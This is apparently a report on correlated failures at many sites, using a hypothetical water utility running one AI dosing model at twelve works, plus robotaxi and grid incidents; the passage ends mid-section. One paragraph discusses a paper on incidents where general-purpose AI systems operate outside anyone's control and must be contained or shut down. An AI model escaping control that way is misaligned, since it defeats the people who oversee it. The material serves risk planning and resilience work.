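At Northmere, λ is 0.001 a day. If beta is zero, only the second term remains, and the chance is 0.001¹², or 10⁻³⁶. The universe is about 5 × 10¹² days old, so independent faults will almost certainly never produce this event. If beta is 0.1, the first term is 0.0001, so the event happens on about one day in 10,000.

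| Beta factor | Faults at a single works | Faults at all twelve together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4 a year | Practically never |
| 0.01 | 4.3 a year | Every 274 years |
| 0.1 | 3.9 a year | Every 27 years |
| 0.5 | 2.2 a year | Every five and a half years |

The average number of faults per site is the same in every row. Beta changes only how the faults are grouped, so a vendor can quote an accurate failure rate per site without telling the customer anything about the risk to the whole company.

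A high beta factor can even make the company's record look better. Northmere has a fault somewhere on about 4.4 days a year if faults are independent, but on about 2.4 days if beta is 0.5, because shared faults happen at multiple sites at the same time.

Northmere can't estimate its beta factor by waiting for shared faults, either. If beta is 0.1, there is an 83% chance that five years will pass without one. If beta is 0.5, the chance is still 40%. At a beta of 0.1, the company would have to keep records for 82 years to have a 95% chance of seeing a shared fault.

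### How large beta might be

Engineers usually assume a beta factor of a few per cent for well-designed hardware. Rausand and Lundteigen report that a checklist in the standard IEC 61508 gives values from 0.5% to 5% for the logic part of a safety system, and from 1% to 10% for sensors and for final elements such as valves. The checklist has 37 questions on topics such as separation, training and environmental control, but Rausand and Lundteigen find many of them ambiguous and the scores somewhat arbitrary.

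Field data suggest that these values are too low. Hauge and colleagues reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations, looking for dangerous failures that had stayed hidden until a test or an emergency. They recommended beta factors of 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment, where an industry handbook had assumed 5% to 7%. Fire dampers were the worst, with 23 of their 44 hidden failures belonging to a shared event. Their recommended beta, which describes a pair of components, was 20%.

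Some installations had no shared failures of certain equipment and others had a great many, so an average may not describe any particular plant. The results still show that components can be much less independent than their designers assumed, even in an industry that takes the problem seriously.

IEC (2010), the part of the standard with the checklist, limits the hardware range to "hardware-related common cause failures", so the range isn't meant for software. Two pumps of the same design leave the factory with small differences and then wear at different speeds, so a weakness in the design tends to break them at different times. Copies of a program are identical and don't wear out, so an input that triggers a mistake in one copy will trigger the same mistake in every copy that receives it.

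*Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) estimates beta factors for the digital system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Its example has eight identical processors, two in each of four separate divisions.

| | Beta for all eight processors | Beta for the two in one division | Independent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.429 | 0.568 | 0.3% |
| Hardware | 0.045 | 0.123 | 83% |

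In this example, almost every software failure would affect more than one processor. But the values come from experts' scores for the design, not from measurements in operation. An older scoring table could not give a result above 0.3, so Bao and colleagues changed it to allow values up to 0.999 and to give more weight to software. They also assumed that all the processors ran the same software, so the high result is unsurprising.

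A high beta factor adds little risk if failures are rare enough. Bao and colleagues estimated the chance of a software failure at only about 1.9 in 10,000. With a chance that low, shared software failures hardly affected the reliability of the whole shutdown system in their analysis. More than 95% of the risk came from control rods that might jam. Shared failures are a bigger concern for Northmere, which expects a dangerous AI fault at each works about every three years.

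Northmere's beta factor is below 1 because its works have different rivers and sensors. Northmere can estimate it roughly by listing the causes of faults at one works. Suppose 12 out of every 20 faults come from the works' own sensors and river, 5 from updates, 2 from regional storms and 1 from the cloud service. Eight of the 20 have shared causes, so beta is 0.4, and the model predicts a fault at all twelve works about every seven years. These proportions are invented, but a list of real faults would be more useful than a value borrowed from a standard for valves.

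Engineers developed the beta factor for duplicate parts that protect the same equipment, so applying it to separate plants goes beyond its original purpose. Even the nuclear industry has not settled how to treat failures across several reactor units. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, lists this as one of two areas where its staff have discussed a need for revised guidance, and warns that the uncertainties could lead analysts to overestimate the risk.

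### Between one site and all of them

In the beta-factor model, a fault affects either one works or all twelve, but real causes often affect several. An update may have reached four works when somebody notices the fault, and a storm may affect the five on the same river system.

The binomial failure rate model allows for this. Shocks arrive at random, and each shock has a certain chance of disabling each site. Suppose Northmere has 3.65 shocks a year, each with a 10% chance of causing a fault at any given works, and that nothing else causes faults. Each works then has a fault on 1 day in 1,000, as before. When one works fails, any other has a 10% chance of failing with it, as with a beta of 0.1, but the two models group the faults very differently.

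| Works that fail together | Beta-factor model | Binomial model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 times a year | 1.4 times a year |
| 2 | About every 50 years, by coincidence | 0.8 times a year |
| 3 to 11 | Practically never | Every two and a half years |
| 12 | Every 27 years | Practically never |

Northmere would need enough staff to handle failures at three or four works every few years if the binomial model is right, but a plan to run the whole company without AI once in a generation if the beta-factor model is right. Data on pairs of works can't show which model is right, because both make the same predictions for every pair.

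The gap grows with the number of sites. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) compared several such models on systems of up to 30 components. With 30 components and a pairwise beta of 20%, the average number that failed in the first event ranged from 1.24, in the model where a shared shock disables every component, to 6.0 in the binomial model.

To use the binomial model, a company has to know how often shocks happen, including those that do no damage. Most companies don't record an update that worked or a storm that the AI handled well. Northmere could start a simple log of every update, flood warning and cloud outage, and record how many works had trouble each time. This would give it useful data much sooner than waiting for all twelve to fail.

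### Measurements of shared error in language models

All twelve works run the same model, so their failures are clearly linked. It is less clear whether AI systems from different companies would fail independently. Researchers have studied this mostly with language models, because they can give hundreds of models the same questions and compare the mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of the studies covered here. It uses models' multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards and looks at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong. The two models picked the same wrong answer much more often than they would have if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random.

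| | First leaderboard | Second leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, if chosen at random | 13% | 33% |
| Same wrong answer, as measured | 42% | 60% |

On the first leaderboard, models from the same company agreed on their errors about 7 percentage points more often, and models with the same basic architecture 8 points more often. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although neither company had announced any connection between the models.

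This agreement rate describes what happens once both models are wrong, not how often one fails when the other does, so it is not a beta factor. Some wrong answers are also more plausible than others, so two models can choose the same one even if they have nothing in common. The finding about accuracy is more worrying, because it suggests that improving each model separately can make their remaining errors more alike.

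Forecasts avoid the problem of tempting answers. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, for the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The error was the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. The average hardly changed (0.78) when Spiro removed the 27% of questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

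Part of that correlation comes from the way Spiro measured error. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because they would make the same error on each question. So a correlation of 0.77 doesn't prove that the models share a particular bias, and the comparison with people holds only if the human study used the same measure. All three models did tend to overestimate the chance that an event would happen.

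Estimates of quantities show a similar pattern. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that the average errors of 15 models had a correlation of 0.83 across all pairs, or 0.60 to 0.69 by measures less sensitive to extreme values. The random variation between a model's repeated answers to the same question was independent, so averaging many answers would remove that variation but leave the shared error. The paper does not identify the cause of the shared error, which could be similar training text, the questions themselves or mistakes in the answer key.

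Unrelated systems can fail together simply because they face the same difficult case. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested how well language models judge what their teammates know or intend. A statistical model that included only the difficulty of each case and the accuracy of each language model predicted 3.8 to 11.2 times as many joint errors as would be expected if the language models' errors were independent. A flood is a difficult case for any dosing system, so a second vendor's AI might well fail on the same day as the first.

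Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested whether similarity between models can predict shared failure. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well two models' answers compressed together, because answers with a similar structure compress better. After adjusting for answer length and the characters used, they compared the 703 pairs of models on ten unrelated sets of questions.

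Pairs of models with less similar answers shared fewer mistakes, with an average correlation of −0.216 (95% confidence interval −0.309 to −0.122) after adjustment for accuracy and similarity of meaning. This accounts for only about 5% of the remaining variation. The correlation was negative in all ten sets, but in six of them it was too uncertain to rule out zero. When models voted in groups of five, groups chosen for their differences gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups.

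Averages over pairs can also understate how often everything fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models, found that all the models in its pool got the same 3% of a set of hard questions wrong, while a standard formula based on the average correlation between pairs predicted 0.5%. The paper notes that this comparison overstates the gap, and the 3% is only a small number of questions, but the result is consistent with the table of works that fail together.

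None of these studies tested a model that controls industrial equipment. Northmere's AI learns from measurements of water and produces a dose, so it wasn't trained on the web pages and books that may give language models the same errors. The researchers also gave every model the same question, whereas the twelve works rarely receive the same readings, which should make their errors less alike. But the studies mostly compared different models, while Northmere runs twelve copies of one, which should make their errors more alike. The results are a good reason to doubt that using a different supplier makes failures independent, but they don't provide a beta factor for a water company.

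Northmere could measure some of this itself. Once a week, each works could do a jar test and record how far the AI's coagulant dose was from the best one. If the errors at the twelve works tended to rise and fall together, the works would be less independent than their separate rivers suggest. Comparing the AI's dose with the formula's would be cheaper but less reliable, because an error in the formula would affect the results at all twelve works. Even a year of measurements in ordinary conditions would provide little evidence about how the AI would perform in a record flood.

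### Reading simultaneous alarms

When alarms sound at several works on the same day, the number of alarms is evidence about the cause. Each works has a 1% chance of a false alarm on any day. If the false alarms are independent, the chance that two or more works have one on the same day is

1 − 0.99¹² − (12 × 0.01 × 0.99¹¹) = 0.6%

which is about twice a year. But a duty engineer doesn't start counting on a random day. The engineer starts when one works calls, and by then there is a 10% chance that at least one of the other eleven will have a false alarm on the same day (1 − 0.99¹¹). A second alarm is a reason to look for a link, but it is weak evidence that there is one.

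A third alarm is much stronger evidence. The table uses the beta-factor model and leaves out unrelated real faults, which are much rarer than false alarms.

| Works with an alarm on the same day | How often false alarms alone would cause this | Chance of a shared fault if beta is 0.1 | Chance of a shared fault if beta is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | Twice a year | 2% | 7% |
| 3 or more | Every 13 years | 33% | 71% |
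| 4 or more | Every 590 years | 96% | 99% |

The figures for two alarms are low partly because the model assumes that a shared fault affects all twelve works, which would normally set off far more than two alarms. In the binomial model, with the same 10% link between any two works, the chance of a shared cause after two or more alarms is about a third. Northmere doesn't know which model is more accurate. It would be sensible to check for a link after the second alarm of the day, and to assume a shared cause after the third until tests show otherwise.

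Two unrelated false alarms on the same day have about an 8% chance of sounding within an hour of each other, so such a pair should occur about once every five years. Alarms minutes apart therefore suggest a sudden shared cause, such as an update or an outage. A slow fault may set off alarms days apart, as in the tabletop scenario, so counting only one day's alarms can miss it.

Alarms at several works can share a cause other than a fault in the AI. Wet weather can set them off while the AI is right, and a mistake in the monitor's software could raise twelve alarms in one morning when nothing is wrong with the water. Jar tests at two of the affected works would usually show whether the doses are bad.

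When none of the twelve monitors raises an alarm, that is weaker evidence that all is well than it seems. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025), a paper on methods for making AI systems safe, gives the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in 10 billion cases if their failures are independent, but once in ten if they are perfectly correlated. Northmere's monitor misses 5% of faults. If it uses the same program and formula everywhere, a shared fault that it misses at one works could go unnoticed at all twelve, so the works still need hand tests when no alarm has sounded.

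The engineer can find the likely cause by asking what the affected works have in common. Suppose the vendor has installed an update at four of the twelve works, and the only three works to raise an alarm are among those four. If the update were unrelated, the chance of this would be 4 in 220, or about 2%. If the three also draw on different rivers, the weather is a poor explanation. To make this comparison at night, the engineer needs a one-page list of each works' river, software version, network connection and the date of its last vendor visit.

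## When every site needs help at once

Once the duty engineer has found what the affected works have in common, somebody still has to help each of them. Northmere wrote its runbook for a single works. The procedure depends on a free repair team, the right part in the store, a vendor who answers the telephone and a duty engineer who isn't already on another call. When twelve works fail together, Northmere may have none of these.

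### Three teams for twelve works

Most AI failures at Northmere don't need a repair team, because the fixed ratio keeps the works running. The hard case is when this fallback fails too. Suppose a regional storm makes every river too muddy for the runbook's highest coagulant dose. Dirt gets through the filters and uses up the chlorine, and twelve operators close their outlet valves on the same morning.

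Each works then needs a team to find a better dose, clean the filters, drain the badly treated water and restart. That takes four hours, including the drive. Northmere has three teams. Its storage tanks are two-thirds full, so at normal demand they last 4,000 ÷ 500 = 8 hours.

If only one of the twelve works fails, a team can repair it with four hours to spare. If all twelve fail at once, each of the three teams can repair two before the tanks run out, so only six are saved.

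| Works | Repair finished after | Time without water |
|---|---|---|
| First three | 4 hours | None |
| Next three | 8 hours | None |
| Next three | 12 hours | 4 hours |
| Last three | 16 hours | 8 hours |

Northmere could test this plan on one works every month, or even on six at once, and it would pass every time. Small delays can also change the result. If each team needs an extra half hour to drive to its second works, the team finishes that repair after 8.5 hours, and only three works keep their supply throughout.

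Spare parts run short in the same way. A company with twelve works might sensibly keep two spare chlorine sensors if it rarely breaks two in a month, but it would need twelve if a power surge ruined one at every works.

The duty engineer's time also runs short when every site needs help at once. The runbook tells each operator to call the engineer within 30 minutes. If twelve operators call at once and each conversation takes ten minutes, the last one waits 110 minutes, and the engineer, still taking calls, misses the one-hour deadline for calling the vendor.

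### San Francisco, December 2025

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, ran out of help in this way on 20 December 2025. A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, then wait in place for the answer. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the remote staff respond to these requests but don't steer, and the car can reject their advice.

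Waymo (2026) gave California's transport regulator the following timeline.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first signals go dark. The cars cross them without notable trouble. |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to its depots, because some of its own buildings have lost power. |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down. Some cars wait at dark intersections. |
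| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends the service and speeds up the effort to park or recall its cars. |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still off. |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the blacked-out area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that, by the regulator's definition, they could not end without outside help. In more than 96% of cases the car then drove on by itself, and in the rest staff had to fetch it. Waymo points out that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

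The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Even if every long stop had been at a dark signal, the cars would have made more than three-quarters of those crossings without stopping for long. That rate would be tolerable for a single car, but with hundreds of cars on the same streets, the long stops were enough to cause jams.

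The city reports more serious consequences than Waymo does. Waymo told the regulator that it knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved its cars. San Francisco's transport authority, SFCTA, reports that at least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had started the blackout.

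Emergency staff also had to wait to reach Waymo. They called Waymo's special hotline 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The mayor got through almost immediately by contacting Waymo's executives. A city supervisor told a hearing in March 2026 that a new state law requires an answer within 30 seconds.

### How the queue grew

A small excess of requests can produce long delays. Waymo hasn't published its numbers, so these are invented. Suppose remote staff can answer ten requests a minute. If the cars send nine a minute, most get a quick answer. If they send twelve, the queue grows by two a minute, so after 55 minutes 110 cars are waiting and a new request waits 11 minutes for an answer.

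Traffic jams can make the queue for help worse. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the system treats every car as a separate case. Before Waymo gave its explanation, Smith also openly speculated that the company had a poor method of sorting requests once they exceeded its capacity. Waymo has since confirmed the backlog and told the March hearing that it had created a kind of triage system, which suggests that the old method could be improved.

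Waymo had two reasons for not stopping sooner. Its rule was to get passengers to their destinations, so it didn't cancel trips at once. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the power company's estimates of when power would return were also too optimistic. A manager who expects power back in half an hour would hesitate to recall hundreds of cars.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He is mostly right, but the rule that made the cars send a request and wait for a reply was part of their design. Waymo had adopted the rule out of caution when its fleet was small, and it had worked in smaller outages.

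### What Waymo changed

Waymo now has an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals, so it can act earlier. It can also mark a region as blacked out. According to Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, the company can send this information to the whole fleet in one message, and cars at dark signals then don't need to send hundreds of separate requests to remote staff.

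KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the company also gave its hotline staff more training and promised a line that stays open during large events.

It is hard to judge whether these changes are enough, because Waymo declined at the hearing to disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic, the ratio of remote staff to cars, or when it would have more capacity. Staffing figures it had published two weeks earlier showed about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If a tenth of the fleet asked for help at once, each worker would have about four requests.

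Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that seven companies answered a US senator's questions about remote help, but none disclosed how often staff intervene. Without knowing how often cars need help on a normal day, nobody outside the companies can work out how much spare capacity they have.

### Wuhan, March 2026

Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped much more abruptly. Police in Wuhan began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026 that its cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said in a video cited by Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) that at least 100 cars had stopped. Some stood in fast lanes or on elevated roads,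 and other vehicles rear-ended several of them. Police reported no injuries.

Many passengers could not get help. TechNode (2026) reports that emergency buttons in the cars failed, customer-service lines were busy and the longest wait was nearly two hours. One passenger said the system repeatedly cut off his emergency calls and he had to ring customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营*, 2026). But another passenger reached an agent within seconds and walked away from the car.

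The robotaxis' doors still opened, but that was little help to passengers on a busy expressway. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger who stayed in his car on an elevated ring road because of the passing traffic. A trip that should have taken 20 minutes took him nearly two hours. Police and Apollo Go staff got passengers out one car at a time and finished in the early hours of the morning.

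Baidu suspended the service in Wuhan. In April, Chinese regulators stopped issuing new permits to all robotaxi companies and told local governments to review their own operations, according to unnamed sources in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Companies could keep running the cars they had but could not add more or expand to new cities. The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), also citing unnamed sources, reports that the review ended in late June and permits gradually resumed. By early August, passengers could order an Apollo Go car again in three outlying districts of Wuhan.

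The cause is much less certain than some of the coverage suggests.

| Statement | What supports it |
|---|---|
| A "system failure" stopped the cars | The police's preliminary finding, which could cover almost anything |
| The cars lost contact with Baidu's computers | The opinion of a professor at Tongji University, an automated message in one car that mentioned a "network issue", and press reports that name no source |
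| The cars stopped because a safety rule told them to when the link failed | Analysts' inference from how such cars normally work |
| Why the link failed, if it did | Nothing published |

A local official said in April that the findings would be made public. In September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed.

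A lost link is the most plausible explanation, because it would account for so many cars stopping at once. In San Francisco, Waymo's staff could reach their cars but were too few. If Baidu's cars in Wuhan did lose their link, more remote staff would not have helped, because they would have had no connection to the cars. In both cities, the people who needed help also overloaded the telephone lines, a problem that a company is unlikely to discover by testing one car.

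### When several companies share the fault

Both fleets belonged to a single company that could see all its cars. Northmere's vendor serves other water companies, and a fault in the vendor's model could affect all of them, but each company sees only its own works.

Suppose the vendor has twenty customers with 240 sites between them, and each site has a 1% chance of a false alarm on any day, as at Northmere. A faulty update sets off alarms at ten sites, each owned by a different company. Each company sees one alarm and, from experience, thinks it is probably false. Anyone who could see all 240 sites would expect two or three false alarms a day, and a day with ten or more only about once in 15 years.

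The vendor is in the best position to notice when several customers have the same problem, but it may not receive the alarms. Northmere's monitor sends its alarms only to Northmere, and the measurements and doses that the vendor sees can both look normal. Northmere's contract should therefore provide for the monitor to send alarms to the vendor automatically, and should require the vendor to tell every customer within an hour if several report the same problem.

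Only the vendor can halt the update before it reaches more sites, list who already has it and compare the failures across all its customers. But the vendor can also run short of support staff. If twenty customers call a support desk with five engineers and each call takes an hour, the last five customers wait three hours. The vendor could message all of them within minutes, even if only to tell them to switch to their fallbacks and that the cause is still unknown.

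A vendor may be reluctant to send that message, because it would be admitting a fault to every customer at once. Waymo was similarly reluctant to give details after the blackout. At a hearing on 9 January 2026, its representative spoke of a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company claimed that its figures on stopped cars were confidential, but released them voluntarily on 30 January, almost six weeks after the blackout.

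Companies that don't trust the vendor or each other to publish their reports can send them to an industry body. The water sector's information centre, WaterISAC, could pass on a warning about a dosing model much as it does about cyber-attacks. This would work only if companies reported within hours, but a company with a single, probably false alarm has little reason to report it. An automatic count of alarms by vendor and software version would avoid that problem and reveal little about any company's business.

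Secrecy about the cause also makes it harder for others to protect themselves. If Baidu's cars stopped because of a lost link, its competitors would want to know how the link failed and whether their own cars would stop too. China reviewed the whole industry, and competitors may have learned this privately from regulators, but they could only guess from the public record.

Mutual aid offers staff and equipment as well as information. In most US states, water utilities belong to networks that lend each other crews, pumps and generators after a disaster, and power companies send thousands of line workers to regions hit by hurricanes. These arrangements work because a hurricane leaves most of the country undamaged, whereas a faulty update can affect every site that installs it, wherever it is. If Northmere's neighbours use the same dosing AI, they will need their own teams when Northmere asks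 for help. Northmere should look for at least one partner with a different vendor, preferably on a different river, and have that partner's staff practise at Northmere's works so they can find the valves quickly in an emergency.

### Response and resilience

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, considers far more extreme events, in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The paper separates response, which means containing the system and then removing the threat, from resilience, which means strengthening infrastructure and institutions beforehand, partly so that society can bear the shutdowns containment may require. At Northmere, repair teams are part of the response and stored water is a form of resilience. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown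 if they know the harm will be manageable. The paper is a conceptual framework and doesn't test this, but the same reasoning applies to a Northmere operator, who can close the outlet valve without much worry if the tank is full. If Northmere had filled its tanks before the storm, they would have lasted 12 hours, and the same three teams would have saved nine works.

### Which works to repair first

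Tanks are rarely all at the same level, so the order of repairs matters. Suppose three works have 4 hours of water left, three have 6, three have 10 and three have 12, so that the average is still 8 hours.

| Order of repair, by hours of water left | Works that run dry | Longest time dry | Total time dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 10, 6, 4 | 6 | 12 hours | 54 hours |
| 4, 6, 10, 12 | 9 | 4 hours | 24 hours |
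| 4, 10, 12, 6 | 3 | 10 hours | 30 hours |

The first order is the worst on almost every measure, and a company could end up using it by accident if its best-staffed works had the fullest tanks and called first. Choosing between the other two is harder. Always going to the emptiest tank leaves nine towns without water for a few hours each. Giving up on the three works with 6 hours left leaves only their three towns without water, but for ten hours.

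Northmere might prefer the second order if short interruptions do little harm, and the third if any loss of pressure means days of boiling water and testing. A hospital without its own tank could change that choice. The duty engineer shouldn't have to decide this alone at night, so head office can write the rule in advance and attach a list of hospitals, dialysis patients and tank sizes. The list also needs current tank levels, which could be missing if the same failure has cut the data links.

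### More hands

The most obvious remedy is more staff. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, wants the federal government to make sure robotaxi companies have backup remote operations for a catastrophic failure, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Cummings and Koopman both favour extra permit conditions for fleets above a certain size that would make companies show they can handle large-scale failures.

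Northmere would need six teams to repair all twelve works in eight hours. Suppose three extra teams on call cost 150,000 a year, and each works that runs dry costs 1 million. The extra teams would then save 6 million in a failure of all twelve. If a shared AI fault strikes every 27 years, and the fallback also fails in one in ten of those cases, the extra teams save an average of only about 22,000 a year. Even with a shared fault every five and a half years, they save about 109,000 a year, which is less than they cost. The calculation leaves out harm to health and storms that make the fallback fail without any AI fault, but it explains why companies seldom keep enough staff for a failure at every site.

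People who normally do other work are cheaper. Northmere could train engineers from head office, keep a contractor on a small retainer or call in off-duty teams. They have to start early. Three off-duty teams that begin work by the fourth hour can each repair one works before the tanks run out, but if they begin in the fifth, they save none. Northmere should therefore call people in as soon as it suspects a shared cause, which its own rule sets at the third alarm of the day, even though it will sometimes pay for a wasted trip.

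Temporary staff also need to reach the site and know what to do there. San Francisco's supervisors discussed whether Waymo could use delivery companies such as DoorDash to help stalled cars. A courier could perhaps close a door that a passenger had left open, but would be less help with a car stuck in a dark intersection. The courier would also have to get through the same traffic jam.

### Letting people on the spot act

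A company can also shorten the queue by giving people at each site more authority. If Northmere's operators could drain the badly treated water and clean the filters before the team came, each visit might take two hours instead of four. Three teams could then visit all twelve works within eight hours, with no extra staff. This works only if the operators have practised those tasks and more than one person is on shift.

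Giving authority to people on the spot works less well when they belong to another organisation. San Francisco's police and firefighters can move stalled robotaxis, and have sometimes done so. City officials object that this turns these workers into unpaid roadside assistance when they are most needed elsewhere. Waymo's representatives accepted that emergency workers should stay focused on emergencies.

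### Needing less help

The best way to avoid a queue for remote help is to design equipment that rarely needs it. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) reports that China has drafted a mandatory standard that would require self-driving cars to handle the situation with their own onboard systems when communications are unstable or remote help fails. Northmere's equivalent is the fixed ratio, along with a dose table that covers worse floods than the current one.

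Waymo's cars asked for confirmation because a human might notice something they had missed, so fewer requests mean fewer checks. A car that crosses a dark intersection without asking will sometimes be wrong, and Waymo hasn't published figures that would show whether the new rule causes more dangerous crossings. An instruction to the whole fleet also adds a risk that all the cars will make the same mistake, for example if somebody marks the wrong region.

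A fix for one kind of surge may do nothing for the next. Knowing about a blackout, for example, would not have helped Waymo with either of two incidents in San Francisco in 2026. Over the Fourth of July holiday, some of its cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). In November, Waymo paused its service in the city after several cars caused jams on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

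The same month, Waymo recalled its robotaxis for a software update, partly because of trouble at intersections where a person was directing traffic, according to Hogan in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. During the December blackout, police had to direct traffic at some of the dark intersections. A car that no longer needs to request help with a dark signal may still need it when a police officer is directing traffic there.

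## When simultaneous shutdowns cause harm

In San Francisco and Wuhan, much of the trouble came from a shortage of help after the cars had stopped. Stopping many sites at once can also do damage by itself, even if every site's protection works as designed. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Each site's protection is right for that site. Stopping costs it little, and carrying on could ruin equipment or hurt people.
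2. All the sites see the same disturbance.
3. Their protection has similar settings, so they all stop at about the same time.
4. The sites share something, such as a power grid or a pipeline, that can absorb a few stops but not all of them together.

If all four hold, the sites can together cause harm that none would cause alone, and an engineer who inspected any one site would find nothing wrong.

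### Northern Virginia, 22 July 2026

Northern Virginia has the world's largest collection of data centres. The utility Dominion Energy owns the power lines there, and PJM runs the wider grid. At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, a wire pulled out of its sleeve on one of Dominion's 230-kilovolt lines, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let the joint overheat.

*July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents PJM's account and Dominion's preliminary findings. The line's protection worked correctly and cut off the short circuit within two or three cycles of the current (33 to 50 milliseconds). The equipment then switched the line back on several times, because faults caused by lightning or a branch often clear by themselves. This fault didn't, so each attempt caused another brief voltage dip.

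| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 07:56:09 | The line shuts off, switches back on at once and shuts off again |
| 07:56:25 and 07:56:30 | One end of the line tries again, then the other |
| 07:56:33 | Dominion logs the loss of 2,970 megawatts (MW) of demand |
| 07:57:25 and 07:57:30 | Both ends try a last time, and the line stays off |
| 07:57:40 | Dominion logs the loss of another 1,099 MW |
| 07:57:40 to 07:59:55 | Dominion disconnects capacitors, which raise the voltage, and connects reactors, which lower it |

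The demand disappeared because data centres had switched to backup power. When demand disappears, power stations keep producing electricity for it, so the grid's frequency rises. The voltage rises too, because less power is flowing through the lines. According to PJM, the high voltage after the first group of data centres switched caused the second group to switch.

The frequency reached 60.092 hertz, above the normal 60. PJM told power stations to produce less and brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes; the rules allow 30. The data centres returned within half an hour. *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that household sensors picked up voltage disturbances as far away as Chicago. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, mentions complaints about flickering lights and strange noises from refrigerators after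 the Virginia events.

So the harm to the shared system was slight, and PJM reports no significant effect on reliability. Dominion's area lost 22% of its demand in about a minute, and the worry is that a future loss could be larger. The area's two largest clusters of data centres can draw up to 4,248 and 2,186 MW, though perhaps not at the same time. If both disconnected at their peaks, the loss would be about two-thirds larger than in July.

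### Three totals for one event

Published figures for the loss differ because they measure different things.

| What the figure measures | Loss in MW |
|---|---|
| The two groups in Dominion's log (2,970 + 1,099) | 4,069 |
| Fall in demand across Dominion's area (17,448 − 13,579) | 3,869 |
| Fall in demand across all of PJM (99,984 − 96,205) | 3,779 |

The last two are net figures, so they also reflect changes in other customers' power use during that minute and any data centre that had already come back. PJM's "approximately 3,800" is its own rounded total. In November, PJM (2026) gave a figure of nearly 3.9 gigawatts, which matches the fall in Dominion's area.

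The times are less consistent than the totals. PJM's demand had already fallen to 96,205 MW at 07:56:45, almost a minute before Dominion logged the second loss. Either the clocks or the readings are inconsistent, or part of the second group disconnected earlier than logged.

### The same six dips two years earlier

Dominion's area had lost about 1,500 MW in the same way on 10 July 2024, and again in February 2025. NERC's incident review *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* explains the 2024 event. A lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line, and the line's equipment tried to switch the line back on. The voltage nearby fell six times to between 25% and 40% of normal, for at most 66 milliseconds each time.

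Put side by side, the two records are almost identical.

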